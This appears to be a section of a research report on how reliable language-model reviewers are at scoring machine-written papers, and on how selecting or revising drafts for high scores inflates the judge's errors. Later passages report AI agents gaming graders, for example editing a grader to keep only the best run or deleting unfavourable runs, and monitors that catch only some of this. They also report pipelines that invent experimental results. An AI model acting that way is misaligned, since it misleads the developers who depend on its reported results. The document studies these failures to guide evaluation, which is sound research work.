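A null result can also come from an experiment that is too weak to detect an effect. To check for this, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered its score somewhat. The experiment easily detected its reactions on all three measures. The artificial reviewer's reaction averaged 1.70 times the ordinary variation caused by harmless edits, compared with 0.13 times for the best real reviewer. The experiment could still have missed a very slight reaction, or a reviewer that caught a few flaws and overlooked the rest.

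Human annotators judged that 90% of the edits they checked made the paper less sound, as intended, though they often disagreed about individual cases. For instance, adding the word "significant" is a serious error only if it refers to a statistical test. Real mistakes also differ from planted ones. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a reviewer that misses flaws under these controlled conditions will also miss them in real papers, but one that catches them may still fail outside those conditions.

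Harmless edits to a paper's spelling and layout can be enough to get a substantially different review. In the experiment, reviews of the original papers and reviews of the edited versions had only 27% to 57% of their points in common, depending on the reviewer.

Other researchers have tested reviewers on naturally occurring errors. In 2025, Son and colleagues, who built a test called SPOT, and Zhang and Abernethy both used retracted papers and errors that the papers' own authors had reported. Dycke and Gurevych cite SPOT as a case where automated reviewers missed obvious errors, and they cite a detection rate of about 40% for GPT-4o-mini from Zhang and Abernethy. Dycke and Gurevych suspect the higher figure reflects errors that a model can find from memory. A model that has read a standard formula many times will notice a wrong version of it, but it has to compare a paper's conclusion with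 its tables to notice that the conclusion goes beyond them.

These experiments used models that are now well out of date, so their detection rates are weak evidence of what a reviewer built in late 2026 would catch. The experiments do show that agreeing with human verdicts and attending to a paper's reasoning are separate abilities, so developers have to test for both.

### Scores for machine-written papers

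Several developers have had both models and people score papers that their own systems wrote. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from 2025. Agent Laboratory is a pipeline that divides research among specialized agents. Language-model reviewers gave its papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, and human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8. The developers of another pipeline, AI-Researcher, asked language models whether each generated paper was comparable to a human paper on the same problem. The share of papers that passed ranged from 13.64% to 81.82%, depending on the model.

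A constant gap of 2.3 points would not affect how papers rank, since every score would rise by the same amount, but it matters a great deal when developers compare the average with a fixed threshold. With a cutoff of 6, Agent Laboratory's average paper passes under model reviewers but falls far short under human reviewers. The AI-Researcher figures are more troubling, because a developer who reported only one judge's scores could truthfully present the same system as a failure or as nearly equal to human researchers.

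Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (*MLReplicate*, 2026) compared six pipelines on the same tasks. They took eight papers that had won awards at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning and reduced each to a description of its hypotheses, experiments and main findings. Each pipeline then had to write its own paper from each description. Three of the 48 attempts produced no manuscript, and eight manuscripts were too short to review. The other 37 went to the automated review system of a conference for AI-written research, which used three reviewer models. One was DeepReviewer, which Dycke and Gurevych had also tested.

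The system accepted ten papers, each of which then received three human reviews, mostly from active researchers or faculty who had reviewed for top conferences. Their average ratings for every pipeline fell between reject and borderline reject, and they reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews. (The abstract describes this figure as a share of the accepted papers, which is impossible with ten papers. The results section describes it as a share of evaluations.) The experiments section of the one accepted paper from AI-Researcher still contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Dataset Name]".

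The human and automated overall ratings had a correlation of 0.29, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.77 for soundness and 0.84 for the importance of the contribution. With ten papers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.29 runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the data are also consistent with strong agreement on the overall ratings. They therefore don't establish that the automated reviewers judged the components well but combined them badly, which is roughly how Gaddipati and colleagues interpret the results.

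Two features of the design probably widened the gap between the human and automated ratings. The experimenters told the human reviewers that every paper was machine-written, to discourage charitable readings. The reviewers also saw only papers that the automated system had accepted, which will include some it overrated but none it wrongly rejected.

The human reviewers were not reliable fact-checkers either. CycleResearcher, the one of the six pipelines that is paired with CycleReviewer, writes papers without running any experiments, so any new experimental result it reports is invented. Yet its papers did slightly better than the others with the human reviewers, who reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 33% of their reviews of them. That was the lowest share among the four pipelines with accepted papers.

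### Comparing the criticisms themselves

Studies of newer models are more favourable, especially when they assess what reviewers write instead of their verdicts. Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists in the physical, biological and health sciences, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own referees and from three AI reviewers. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. A criticism that did well on all three counted as "fully positive".

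| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human referee, but their correct points were more often important. GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant lead over the best human in fully positive criticisms, while the other two models were level with the best human. These results are impressive because the human referees were reviewing for some of the most selective journals in science, and the best of them had outperformed one or two colleagues.

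The percentages favour reviewers who make fewer criticisms. Each AI reviewer could make at most five criticisms per paper, whereas human reviews averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for the AI, but it also encourages a reviewer to drop its weaker points. Across all the papers, the top-rated humans received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human's in 48.6% of cases, which is close to parity.

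These AI reviewers could also go beyond the PDF by opening the supplementary files and source code, running commands and searching the web. The experimenters blocked the publishers' sites so that the reviewers could not find the published version. One reviewer of a paper about simulating molecules found in the code that a central calculation had no protection against a certain kind of input, and reported that a small reproduction crashed when given such an input. A reviewer with only the text could have suspected this problem but not confirmed it.

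Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield, losing track of material spread over long files, or treating minor issues as serious. In the pairs of points that Kim and colleagues compared, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two humans. Models that detect the same problems may also miss the same ones, so a second model used as a held-out judge may not catch what the first missed.

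Kim and colleagues turned their ratings into PeerReview Bench, an automatic test for newer models. The best F1 score they report is 50.5%, for Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 48.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 41.4%.

The most favourable evidence comes from a Harvard study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compares a leading model with human reviewers working under unusually good conditions. It covers 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on a manuscript before its author submits it to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

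Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two reviews of each manuscript, one using the same instructions as the human experts and one using a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews. It saw each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area, such as methods and use of sources. They found no fabricated sources in the AI reviews, and the proportion of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reviews.

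A language model may favour another model's reviews because of their style. King and Worthington tested this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and they also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. In a later check, GPT-5.5 read the full manuscripts as well as the reviews, and Dolan reports that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. Three former journal editors each judged the same ten pairs without knowing which reviews were the AI's, and they preferred the AI review in a large majority of cases. Their thirty judgements are a small sample, but they test the preference without relying on a language model.

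The two studies disagree about accuracy. In Kim and colleagues' study, the AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the best human, while in King and Worthington's, they made far fewer than the human experts. Better models may explain much of the difference, since Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any of the three models that the 45 scientists assessed. But the studies also covered different fields and used different methods of checking. Two smaller comparisons from 2026 that King and Worthington cite also had conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while at a cardiology journal, two editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

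Automated reviewers that use current models can give specific criticism of a draft, and it is often at least as good as a good human referee's.

### Good criticism and dependable scores

King and Worthington's human experts were told to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper met a particular standard, and in one condition the AI worked from the same instructions. The study therefore compares advice and doesn't test decisions about which papers are good enough, which a pipeline needs from its reviewer if it selects papers by score. It also didn't measure whether the papers improved after revision. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts the study as a limited demonstration that AI reviews can do the human job of improving papers, but thinks that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts.

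Kim and colleagues' papers can't settle the matter either, because journals had published all 82 of them. Calculating a false positive rate requires rejected papers.

Criticism is also easier to use safely than a score. If one in seven of a reviewer's points is wrong, the author can check them all, ignore the wrong ones and benefit from the rest, losing only some time. But the review won't show the author which flaws the reviewer missed, and those flaws make the score too high. The studies of criticisms mainly measure how often a reviewer's points are right, while Dycke and Gurevych measured whether a known flaw changed the review at all. A reviewer could do very well on the first test and badly on the second, for example by making five excellent points about a paper and missing a sixth problem that invalidates the result.

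Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They write that helpful or human-like reviews do not establish that an evaluation is reliable, and that tests on a fixed set of papers can overestimate a reviewer's reliability once authors can query it and adapt. They also note that if a score rises while the scientific content stays the same, the reviewer is sensitive to presentation, but the revision may have made the paper clearer rather than manipulated the reviewer.

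Every accuracy figure for the Automated Reviewer, including its false positive rate of 0.52, comes from papers that people submitted to ICLR for human review. Nobody had selected or revised those papers to raise their Automated Reviewer scores. When a pipeline generates a hundred drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, the reviewer's error rate on papers selected this way could be much higher.

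## Why selecting for high scores favours errors the judge misses

A simple model shows how selection can turn a judge's ordinary errors into a systematic one. Write a paper's score as

s = q + b

where *q* is the paper's true quality and *b* is whatever impresses the judge without being quality. A confident abstract adds to *b*, and so does an untuned baseline that the reviewer fails to notice. Clumsy English can make *b* negative. The size of *b* is the proxy-quality gap.

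### The best of a hundred papers

Suppose that a paper's quality *q* and the judge's error *b* are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's errors then cancel out over all papers. Variances add, so the score *q* + *b* has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the highest-scoring of 100 papers has an average score of 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Because *q* and *b* have the same distribution, each contributes half of that score on average.

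| Papers to choose from | Average winning score | Part that is quality | Part that is *b* | Quality if a perfect judge chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Selection is worthwhile here because the best of 100 papers is much better than a random one, and selecting with the imperfect judge achieves 71% of the gain possible with a perfect judge. But a developer who treats the score of 3.55 as the paper's true quality overestimates that quality by a factor of two, and the overestimate grows with every batch of drafts. Akhbari calls this the "overfitting tax". In a search that generates new candidates from old ones, the tax depends on the total number of candidates scored, so spreading the same budget over more generations may not reduce it.

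The even split comes from the equal variances. For a score of *s*, the expected quality is

E[q | s] = s · Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(b))

This is a special case of a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If *r* is the correlation between score and quality, quality makes up *r*² of the winning score, and selection achieves a fraction *r* of the gain that a perfect judge would achieve. In the table, *r* is 0.71.

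Real judges can do much worse, particularly when the candidates resemble each other. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help anyone choose between answers to the same one. When the judge picked the best of four answers, it captured 21% of the possible gain, a little less than the 27% that the formula predicts. Likewise, a reviewer validated on conference papers about many topics may be considerably worse at ranking eight drafts of the same idea than its validation results suggest.

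### What makes quality stall or fall

In this model, more selection always brings more quality, but selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this mild case regressional and consider it unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Here that means halving every score, which corrects the developer's estimate of quality but doesn't change which paper wins.

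Quality stalls or falls only if something in the model changes. One possible change is a trade-off between *q* and *b*, since a pipeline has a limited budget and computing time spent polishing figures is not spent tuning a baseline. A trade-off alone is not enough. If *q* and *b* have equal variances, quality still makes up half of the winning score, however strong the trade-off, unless the two cancel completely. Quality falls only if *b* also varies much more than *q*. With a standard deviation of 2 for *b* and a correlation of −0.6 between the two, the highest-scoring of 100 papers has an average score of 4.04 and an average quality of −0.31, which is lower than the average quality of a paper picked at random.

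A validation test would catch that judge, since its scores fall as quality rises across the whole range of papers. A trade-off that appears only among the highest-scoring papers is harder to notice. In ordinary drafts, clear writing and careful experiments may go together because both come from a run that went well. In the highest-scoring drafts, the writing is already clear, and the easiest way to gain another point may be to claim more than the results support. This is Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal variant, in which selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.

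The third possibility is that the search can raise *b* with less effort than *q*. Suppose an hour of extra experiments raises a paper's quality by 0.1, while an hour of rewriting raises *b* by 0.3. A system that maximizes the score will spend all its time rewriting. Quality then stops improving, and it falls if the rewriting removes caveats the paper needed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, describes the optimizer as favouring the region where judge and task diverge, "because that is where score is cheapest". Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme would class this as a causal failure, because the system raises the score directly without improving the paper. This failure can occur when the system edits drafts, but not when it only chooses among finished ones.

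Their fourth variant, adversarial, requires an agent whose goals differ from those of the person using the measure. The other three can occur even when nothing in the system has a goal concerning the judge.

### The curves measured in 2022

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the best-known measurements of quality rising and then falling as optimization continued. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on its preference labels, optimized chatbot answers against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

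They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n*, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers. To measure how far each had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the answers that come out of the optimization with those the model wrote at the start. For best-of-*n* they calculated it as

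KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This distance grows slowly. It is 0.8 for the best of 5, 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10 for the best of 60,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the gold score followed these curves:

- **Best-of-*n*:** R(d) = d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors then lower it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using runs of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

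Larger proxy models had a smaller β and so withstood more optimization, and more training data also raised gold scores. The size of the model writing the answers had surprisingly little effect on the gap between proxy and gold scores, which was almost the same with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning covered far more KL distance than best-of-*n* for a similar improvement, so KL distance is a poor way to compare the two methods.

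Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to extremal error. Simple regressional error can't explain it, because quality would then rise whenever the score did. They did not expect adversarial behaviour from models as weak as the ones they studied, and they warned that stronger models might not follow the same pattern.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that the distance formula gives only an upper bound on the true distance. For instance, if all 100 candidates tie, choosing the "best" is a random draw and the true distance is zero.

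The shape of the curves is more useful today than the numbers. The numbers came from GPT-3-era models writing short answers, so a developer can't use them to work out how many research papers to generate before quality peaks.

A more recent experiment, Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), used program tests to measure correctness. A small Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 programming problems and judged them without running them. With one solution per problem, the model accepted about 47% and 27% passed the hidden tests. When it chose its favourite of 16, it accepted about 88% of its choices, but only 29% passed. The pass rate barely changed, so almost all of the apparent improvement was *b*. A larger judge from the same family narrowed the gap between the acceptance and pass rates from 59 points to 38.

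### Heavy tails, and a scale that stops at ten

Another assumption of the simple model is that enormous errors are practically impossible. A standard normal variable exceeds 4 about once in 32,000 draws and exceeds 8 less than once in a trillion. A paper that scores 8 is therefore likely to have a *q* and a *b* of about 4 each, which makes it both excellent and overrated.

Some errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case the likeliest route to a very high score is an ordinary paper with one huge error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove what this does to selection. If *b* is independent of *q* and heavy-tailed (with some technical conditions), and the tail of *q* is sufficiently lighter, then

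lim E[q | q + b ≥ t] = E[q] as t → ∞

If the judge's error *b* has a sufficiently heavy tail, the expected quality of the papers that clear the bar *t* falls to that of a randomly chosen paper as *t* rises. If *b* has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality grows without limit. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the error's tail is decisive. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which excessive optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

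Test data leaking into training is a plausible source of rare, very large errors in research code, because it can make a mediocre method look like a breakthrough. Suppose one experiment in 100 has such a leak, the reviewer never notices, and it adds 10 points to the score in the simple model. The highest-scoring of 10 papers then has an average quality of 0.99, but the highest-scoring of 100 averages only 0.77, because there is a 63% chance that it is a leaky paper. With thousands of drafts, quality would begin to rise again as leaky papers competed with one another. If the errors were truly heavy-tailed, however, generating more drafts would keep turning up larger errors.

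Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They think the fall that Gao and colleagues saw came from a dependence between error and quality. One of their examples shows that it helps little if a judge's errors average zero. If a judge scores very good and very bad papers perfectly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones, as often too high as too low, a score five standard deviations above the mean comes from a mediocre paper thousands of times more often than from an excellent one.

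A scale from 1 to 10 changes the theorem's conclusion, because the threshold can't rise past 10 and no error can be larger than 9 points. Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded reward can prevent the catastrophic case. But a bounded scale makes papers pile up near the top. Suppose one draft in 200 is excellent and gets a 9, and one in 100 is leaky and also gets a 9. Writing more drafts makes a 9 easier to obtain, but two thirds of the 9s are leaky whether the pipeline writes 200 drafts or 20,000.

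In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same limit in code generation. Models wrote programs until one passed a set of unit tests, but some programs that passed were wrong. Further attempts could not make a passing program more likely to be correct, so even with unlimited attempts a weak model often could not match a single attempt by a stronger one. When they penalised each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

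Coarse scores also hide differences that a judge can notice. Landesberg's judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and the top answer tied with at least one other 99% of the time. When the judge compared two answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21% when it scored them separately. A capped scale also hides differences if a few discoveries are worth vastly more than the rest, because a reviewer that can't score above 10 can't show how much better they are.

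### More reviews and more tries

Developers often average several reviews of each paper, which removes only some of the error. Split *b* into a shared part *c*, which every review by that model contains, and a random part *eᵢ*, which differs between reviews. The average of *M* reviews is

s̄ = q + c + (e₁ + … + e_M)/M

If the random parts are independent, averaging *M* reviews shrinks their contribution to the variance as 1/*M*, while the variance of *c* stays the same. With a variance of 1 for each part, the total error variance is 2 for one review, 1.2 for five and 1.01 for a hundred. As *M* grows, the total approaches 1, the error variance of the judge in the first table, and *b* makes up half of that judge's scores for winning papers.

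*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers' scores for papers submitted to ICLR 2026 had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. If one common component explains the agreement among AI reviewers, it accounts for about half the variance of a single score and 83% of the variance of a five-review average. That component includes real quality as well as shared bias. But on these figures, averaging any number of AI reviews could raise the correlation with a human score only from 0.15 to about 0.21. Human scores are noisy too, so the part of the AI scores that doesn't match them isn't necessarily all bias.

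A panel of different models helps more than repeated calls to one model, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In Zhou's programming experiment, three judges from two model families accepted 45%, 60% and 26% of the wrong programs. If their errors had been independent, 7% of the wrong programs would have passed all three judges. In fact, 16% did.

Rewriting the judge's instructions may not remove the shared part either. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a code-quality judge that was revised six times and compared with expert labels for 54 repositories. Stricter definitions and additional checks did not raise agreement above its ceiling. Only the last revision did, which required the judge to write its reasons before its score and raised exact agreement by five repositories, to 28. The paper also reports that tuning the judge on ten cases had fitted it to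 those ten rather than to human judgement in general, which is the same selection effect acting on the judge itself.

Repeated tries also make a weak paper more likely to pass. The Automated Reviewer has a false positive rate of 0.52, so a weak paper given five independent tries would have a 1 − 0.48⁵, or 97.5%, chance of passing at least once.

That figure is too high for one fixed judge, because its verdicts on the same paper are not independent. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising papers, reports that rerunning a language-model reviewer gives far more consistent decisions than two human committees do. If the verdict never changed, five tries would be no better than one, and the chance of a pass would stay at 52%. Suppose instead that half of the weak papers pass 90% of the time and the other half 14% of the time. The average is still 52%, but the chance of at least one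 pass in five tries is 76%. For five drafts of one paper, the chance probably also lies between 52% and the original figure, since the drafts share an idea, results and a writing style.

*APRES* treats this consistency as a sign that the signal is more reliable. Consistency does remove luck, but a consistent reviewer may still overlook the same flaw every time. This can even make matters worse in a system that learns from its attempts, because a way of describing a baseline that gets past a fixed reviewer once will probably work again. An author who gets a weak paper past a human committee by luck learns little that will help with the next one.

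### Persuasion that nobody intended

This can happen even when the writer isn't trying to mislead the judge. In the simple model, the writer produces 100 drafts whose errors average zero, and the selection rule only compares scores, yet the winning draft's *b* averages 1.77. Its abstract may be unusually confident, or its baseline unusually weak, simply because drafts vary and the judge scored this one highest, even if nothing is wrong with the writer's instructions, reasoning or typical draft.

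A model can also reason about how its work will be scored. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies this in agents that carry out machine-learning tasks graded by a program. An agent may read the grading code or infer how it works, then shape its solution to the measure instead of the task. One agent edited a grader to keep only the best run instead of the average. A writer whose work goes to a learned judge could do something similar by studying the review form and leaving out the experiment most likely to draw criticism. This is closer to the adversarial variant, although an agent following an instruction to maximize a score needn't have any further goal.

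Selection and a writer that tailors its drafts to the reviewer can produce identical winning papers. One good way for a developer to tell them apart is to check the discarded drafts. Selection alone inflates only the winner's score and leaves the average draft's score unchanged, whereas tailoring inflates the drafts' scores before any are chosen. The inflation from selection therefore disappears when the pipeline writes one draft and keeps it. The *PaperAnchor* experiment came close to this test, and its improvement became unreliable once the experimenters stopped keeping the best of three drafts.

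Developers can also vary what they tell the writer about the reviewer while keeping the actual reviewer the same. For a random half of the topics, they could say that the reviewer cares most about theory, and for the rest, that it cares most about large experiments. If the drafts' claims or omissions change with the description, the writer is responding to its reviewer. If they don't, and only the selected drafts are inflated, selection is the better explanation. This test is harder to interpret if the writer was trained to get high scores, because it may have learned to inflate drafts whatever it is told.

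The record of the run provides more direct evidence of whether an agent gamed its score. Li and colleagues argue that the score alone can't show this, and that someone has to examine the steps the agent took. Selection would not easily explain a plan to hide a weak result, or a command that deletes an unfavourable run after the agent has read the grading rules. Such steps are hard to find, however. Li and colleagues tested monitors on 169 records that contained known cases of gaming, most of which they had inserted themselves. The median record had 264 commands, one of which was part of the gaming. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the gaming commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were part of the gaming. A clean report from a monitor is therefore only moderate evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

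Gaming the measure and selecting for high scores need different remedies. In preliminary runs, Li and colleagues' agents rarely gamed the measure when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The same instruction would do little about selection, because an honest writer's drafts still vary, and choosing the highest-scoring one still favours drafts that the judge overrates.

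## Revising a paper until the reviewer's score rises

A pipeline that revises its drafts can work towards a high score instead of relying on one of several finished drafts to score well. After each round of criticism and changes, the reviewer scores the new version, and the system keeps whichever version scored better.

Systems apply that last step at different times, which affects how to interpret a gain. *APRES*, built at Meta, compares scores after every edit and starts the next edit from the best version so far, for up to 120 rounds. In *AppliedScientist*, each revision builds on the one before it even if the score went down, and the developers pick each paper's best version afterwards. *Review Arcade* runs ten rounds of edits and compares the last version with the first, so it is the only one of the three in which the measured score can fall as easily as it rises.

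### Three ways to answer a criticism

Suppose the reviewer of paper E, the overrated paper with the untuned baseline, writes that the baseline looks weak. The writer could tune the older method as carefully as the new one and rerun the comparison, which adds evidence and may erase the paper's result. It could explain exactly how it tuned each method, which makes the paper clearer and, in this case, the flaw easier to find. Or it could leave the comparison alone and describe the baseline so that it sounds adequate, which changes the verdict without changing the evidence.

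New evidence can raise a paper's quality, *q*, while framing raises only the error, *b*. Clearer writing is harder to classify. A sound result is of little use if nobody can follow it, and a reviewer who misread the first draft may have underrated it, so a higher score for a clearer draft can correct an earlier mistake.

*APRES* provides the best evidence that people value such changes. Its writer could edit the text but not the results tables. The developers showed 364 pairs of original and revised conference papers to people who had a relevant PhD or were working towards one. Three people judged each pair without knowing which version was the revision. A majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs (79%), and all three judges preferred it in 174.

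The raters chose the version that seemed higher in quality, and framing can persuade people too. They would have had to check a claim against the tables to notice that it had become stronger than its evidence. The developers acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the model left the science unchanged. The experiment shows that a language model can revise papers so that both people and models prefer them, but it doesn't show whether the revised papers are clearer or just more persuasive.

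### New experiments for thirty existing papers

*AppliedScientist* gives the writing agent much more room to add evidence. Its developers collected 30 ICLR papers with public code, 25 of them rejected and five narrowly accepted. The agent receives a paper, its code and a review. It can search the literature, repair the code, add baselines, run new experiments and rewrite the manuscript, but it must keep the paper's central contribution. It records a criticism as unresolved if answering it would require a different contribution. Five rounds take about nine hours on one graphics processor and cost about $65 per paper.

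The agent remembers every earlier draft, result and review, including the scores. The reviewer sees only the latest manuscript, so it cannot reward a paper just for having changed. The reviewer judges novelty by searching an index of about a million papers, but its instructions include the line "You do NOT audit code or process compliance". The experiments are real, but the reviewer sees only the agent's account of them.

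One of the revised papers is about hidden triggers that make image models misbehave. The trigger covers 10% of the picture, and even an untampered model performs worse when part of its input is covered. The revision measures this effect separately and corrects the paper's earlier evaluation. The reviewer praised the correction, complained that another result was based on only 15 test cases, and gave the paper 6 out of 10. If the manuscript describes the new measurements accurately, this revision made the paper sounder.

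The developers compared three kinds of guidance:

- **Conference reviews first.** The original human reviews guided the first revision, and the automated reviewer guided the other four.
- **Automated reviews throughout.** The automated reviewer guided all five revisions.
- **Self-revision.** The agent received the same instruction to criticise its own paper in every round.

Papers revised with either kind of outside guidance gained much more than self-revised papers, and the two guided groups finished with nearly the same average score. However, the same reviewer supplied the guidance and awarded the scores. A writer who knows a reviewer's objections can score higher with that reviewer than another writer whose work is equally good. The comparison therefore shows that the guidance raised this reviewer's scores, but not how much it improved the research.

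The types of criticism that the agent resolved are more informative. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing baselines and unsupported claims, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. The rule against changing the central contribution explains much of this difference. Still, if the agent had mainly been talking the reviewer round, novelty would have been a natural place to succeed, since an author can make an old idea sound new without running anything. The reviewer's literature search may have prevented this. When the developers checked the 17 idea-related objections that survived to the last round, 14 cited specific earlier work, and all 23 cited papers existed and were relevant. (In two cases the "earlier work" was a preprint of the same paper, which the developers counted as a valid objection.)

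Better execution would not get every rejected paper accepted. The developers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify the criticisms of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected. Poor execution accounted for 48% of the rejections, a weak idea for 35%, and both for 17%.

### How much comes from picking the best version

The guiding reviewer's average rose by 1.16 points between the original papers and each paper's best revision, so part of the rise reflects selection. *AppliedScientist* lists every score for ten randomly chosen papers from the condition that began with conference reviews, which allows a rough check:

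| Version | Average score of the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 |
| Revision 5 | 5.8 |
| Each paper's best revision | 6.6 |

The best revisions scored 1.3 points above the originals, but the last revisions scored only 0.5 above them. A user who ran five rounds and took the final draft would get the smaller gain, and ten papers are too few to measure it precisely. One paper on graph learning scored 5, 3, 6, 4, 5 and 5. The agent had fixed eight of the paper's ten execution weaknesses, but the last score was the same as the first.

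The scores for a paper's five revisions have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If all of that variation were noise, the highest score would be about 1.2 points above the paper's average, which is as large as the reported gain of 1.16. This calculation overstates the role of luck, because some of the variation must reflect real differences between versions. The developers also report that the averages for all 30 papers rose over successive rounds, and those averages don't depend on selecting the highest-scoring version. It is therefore credible that revision raises scores, but 1.16 points is too high an estimate of the increase.

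The missing control is to review the unrevised paper repeatedly. *Review Arcade* includes it, for 984 papers submitted to language-processing conferences. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, both reviewed and edited the papers, scoring them from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. It ran no experiments. The experimenters tried three sets of editing instructions and compared each paper's first score with its score after ten rounds:

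| What happened between the two scores | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only repeated reviews | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Superficial edits only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Edits with no explicit limit on their depth | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Any edit that might win acceptance, including invented evidence | 28% | 36% | 36% |

The abstract of *Review Arcade* correctly reports that revision raised the scores of 36% of papers, but 27% rose without any editing. Superficial editing had a statistically clear effect, which was larger for papers that the conferences had rejected. Of those, 42% rose and 19% fell. Both effects are small by the usual conventions. Allowing the model to invent evidence gave no further advantage, perhaps because it rarely did so or because the additions contradicted the rest of the paper.

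No person or second model scored the edited papers, so the experiment can't show whether the modest gain came from clearer writing or from framing.

### What a second judge's approval is worth

*AppliedScientist* does have a held-out judge, Stanford Reviewer, a web-based automated reviewer whose reviews the writing agent never saw. It graded every version in the condition that began with conference reviews. Its average score rose from 5.50 for the originals to 6.15 for the best revisions, and the number of papers scoring at least 6 rose from 3 to 19. The developers conclude that the revisions improved the papers' quality instead of just optimising towards a single reviewer.

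Stanford Reviewer's average also rose, which a quirk unique to the guiding reviewer would not explain. The gains may still not be genuine, because the two reviewers may share errors. If both reward a paper for having more ablation tables, whatever the tables contain, adding tables will raise both scores. No human reviewers rated the revised papers.

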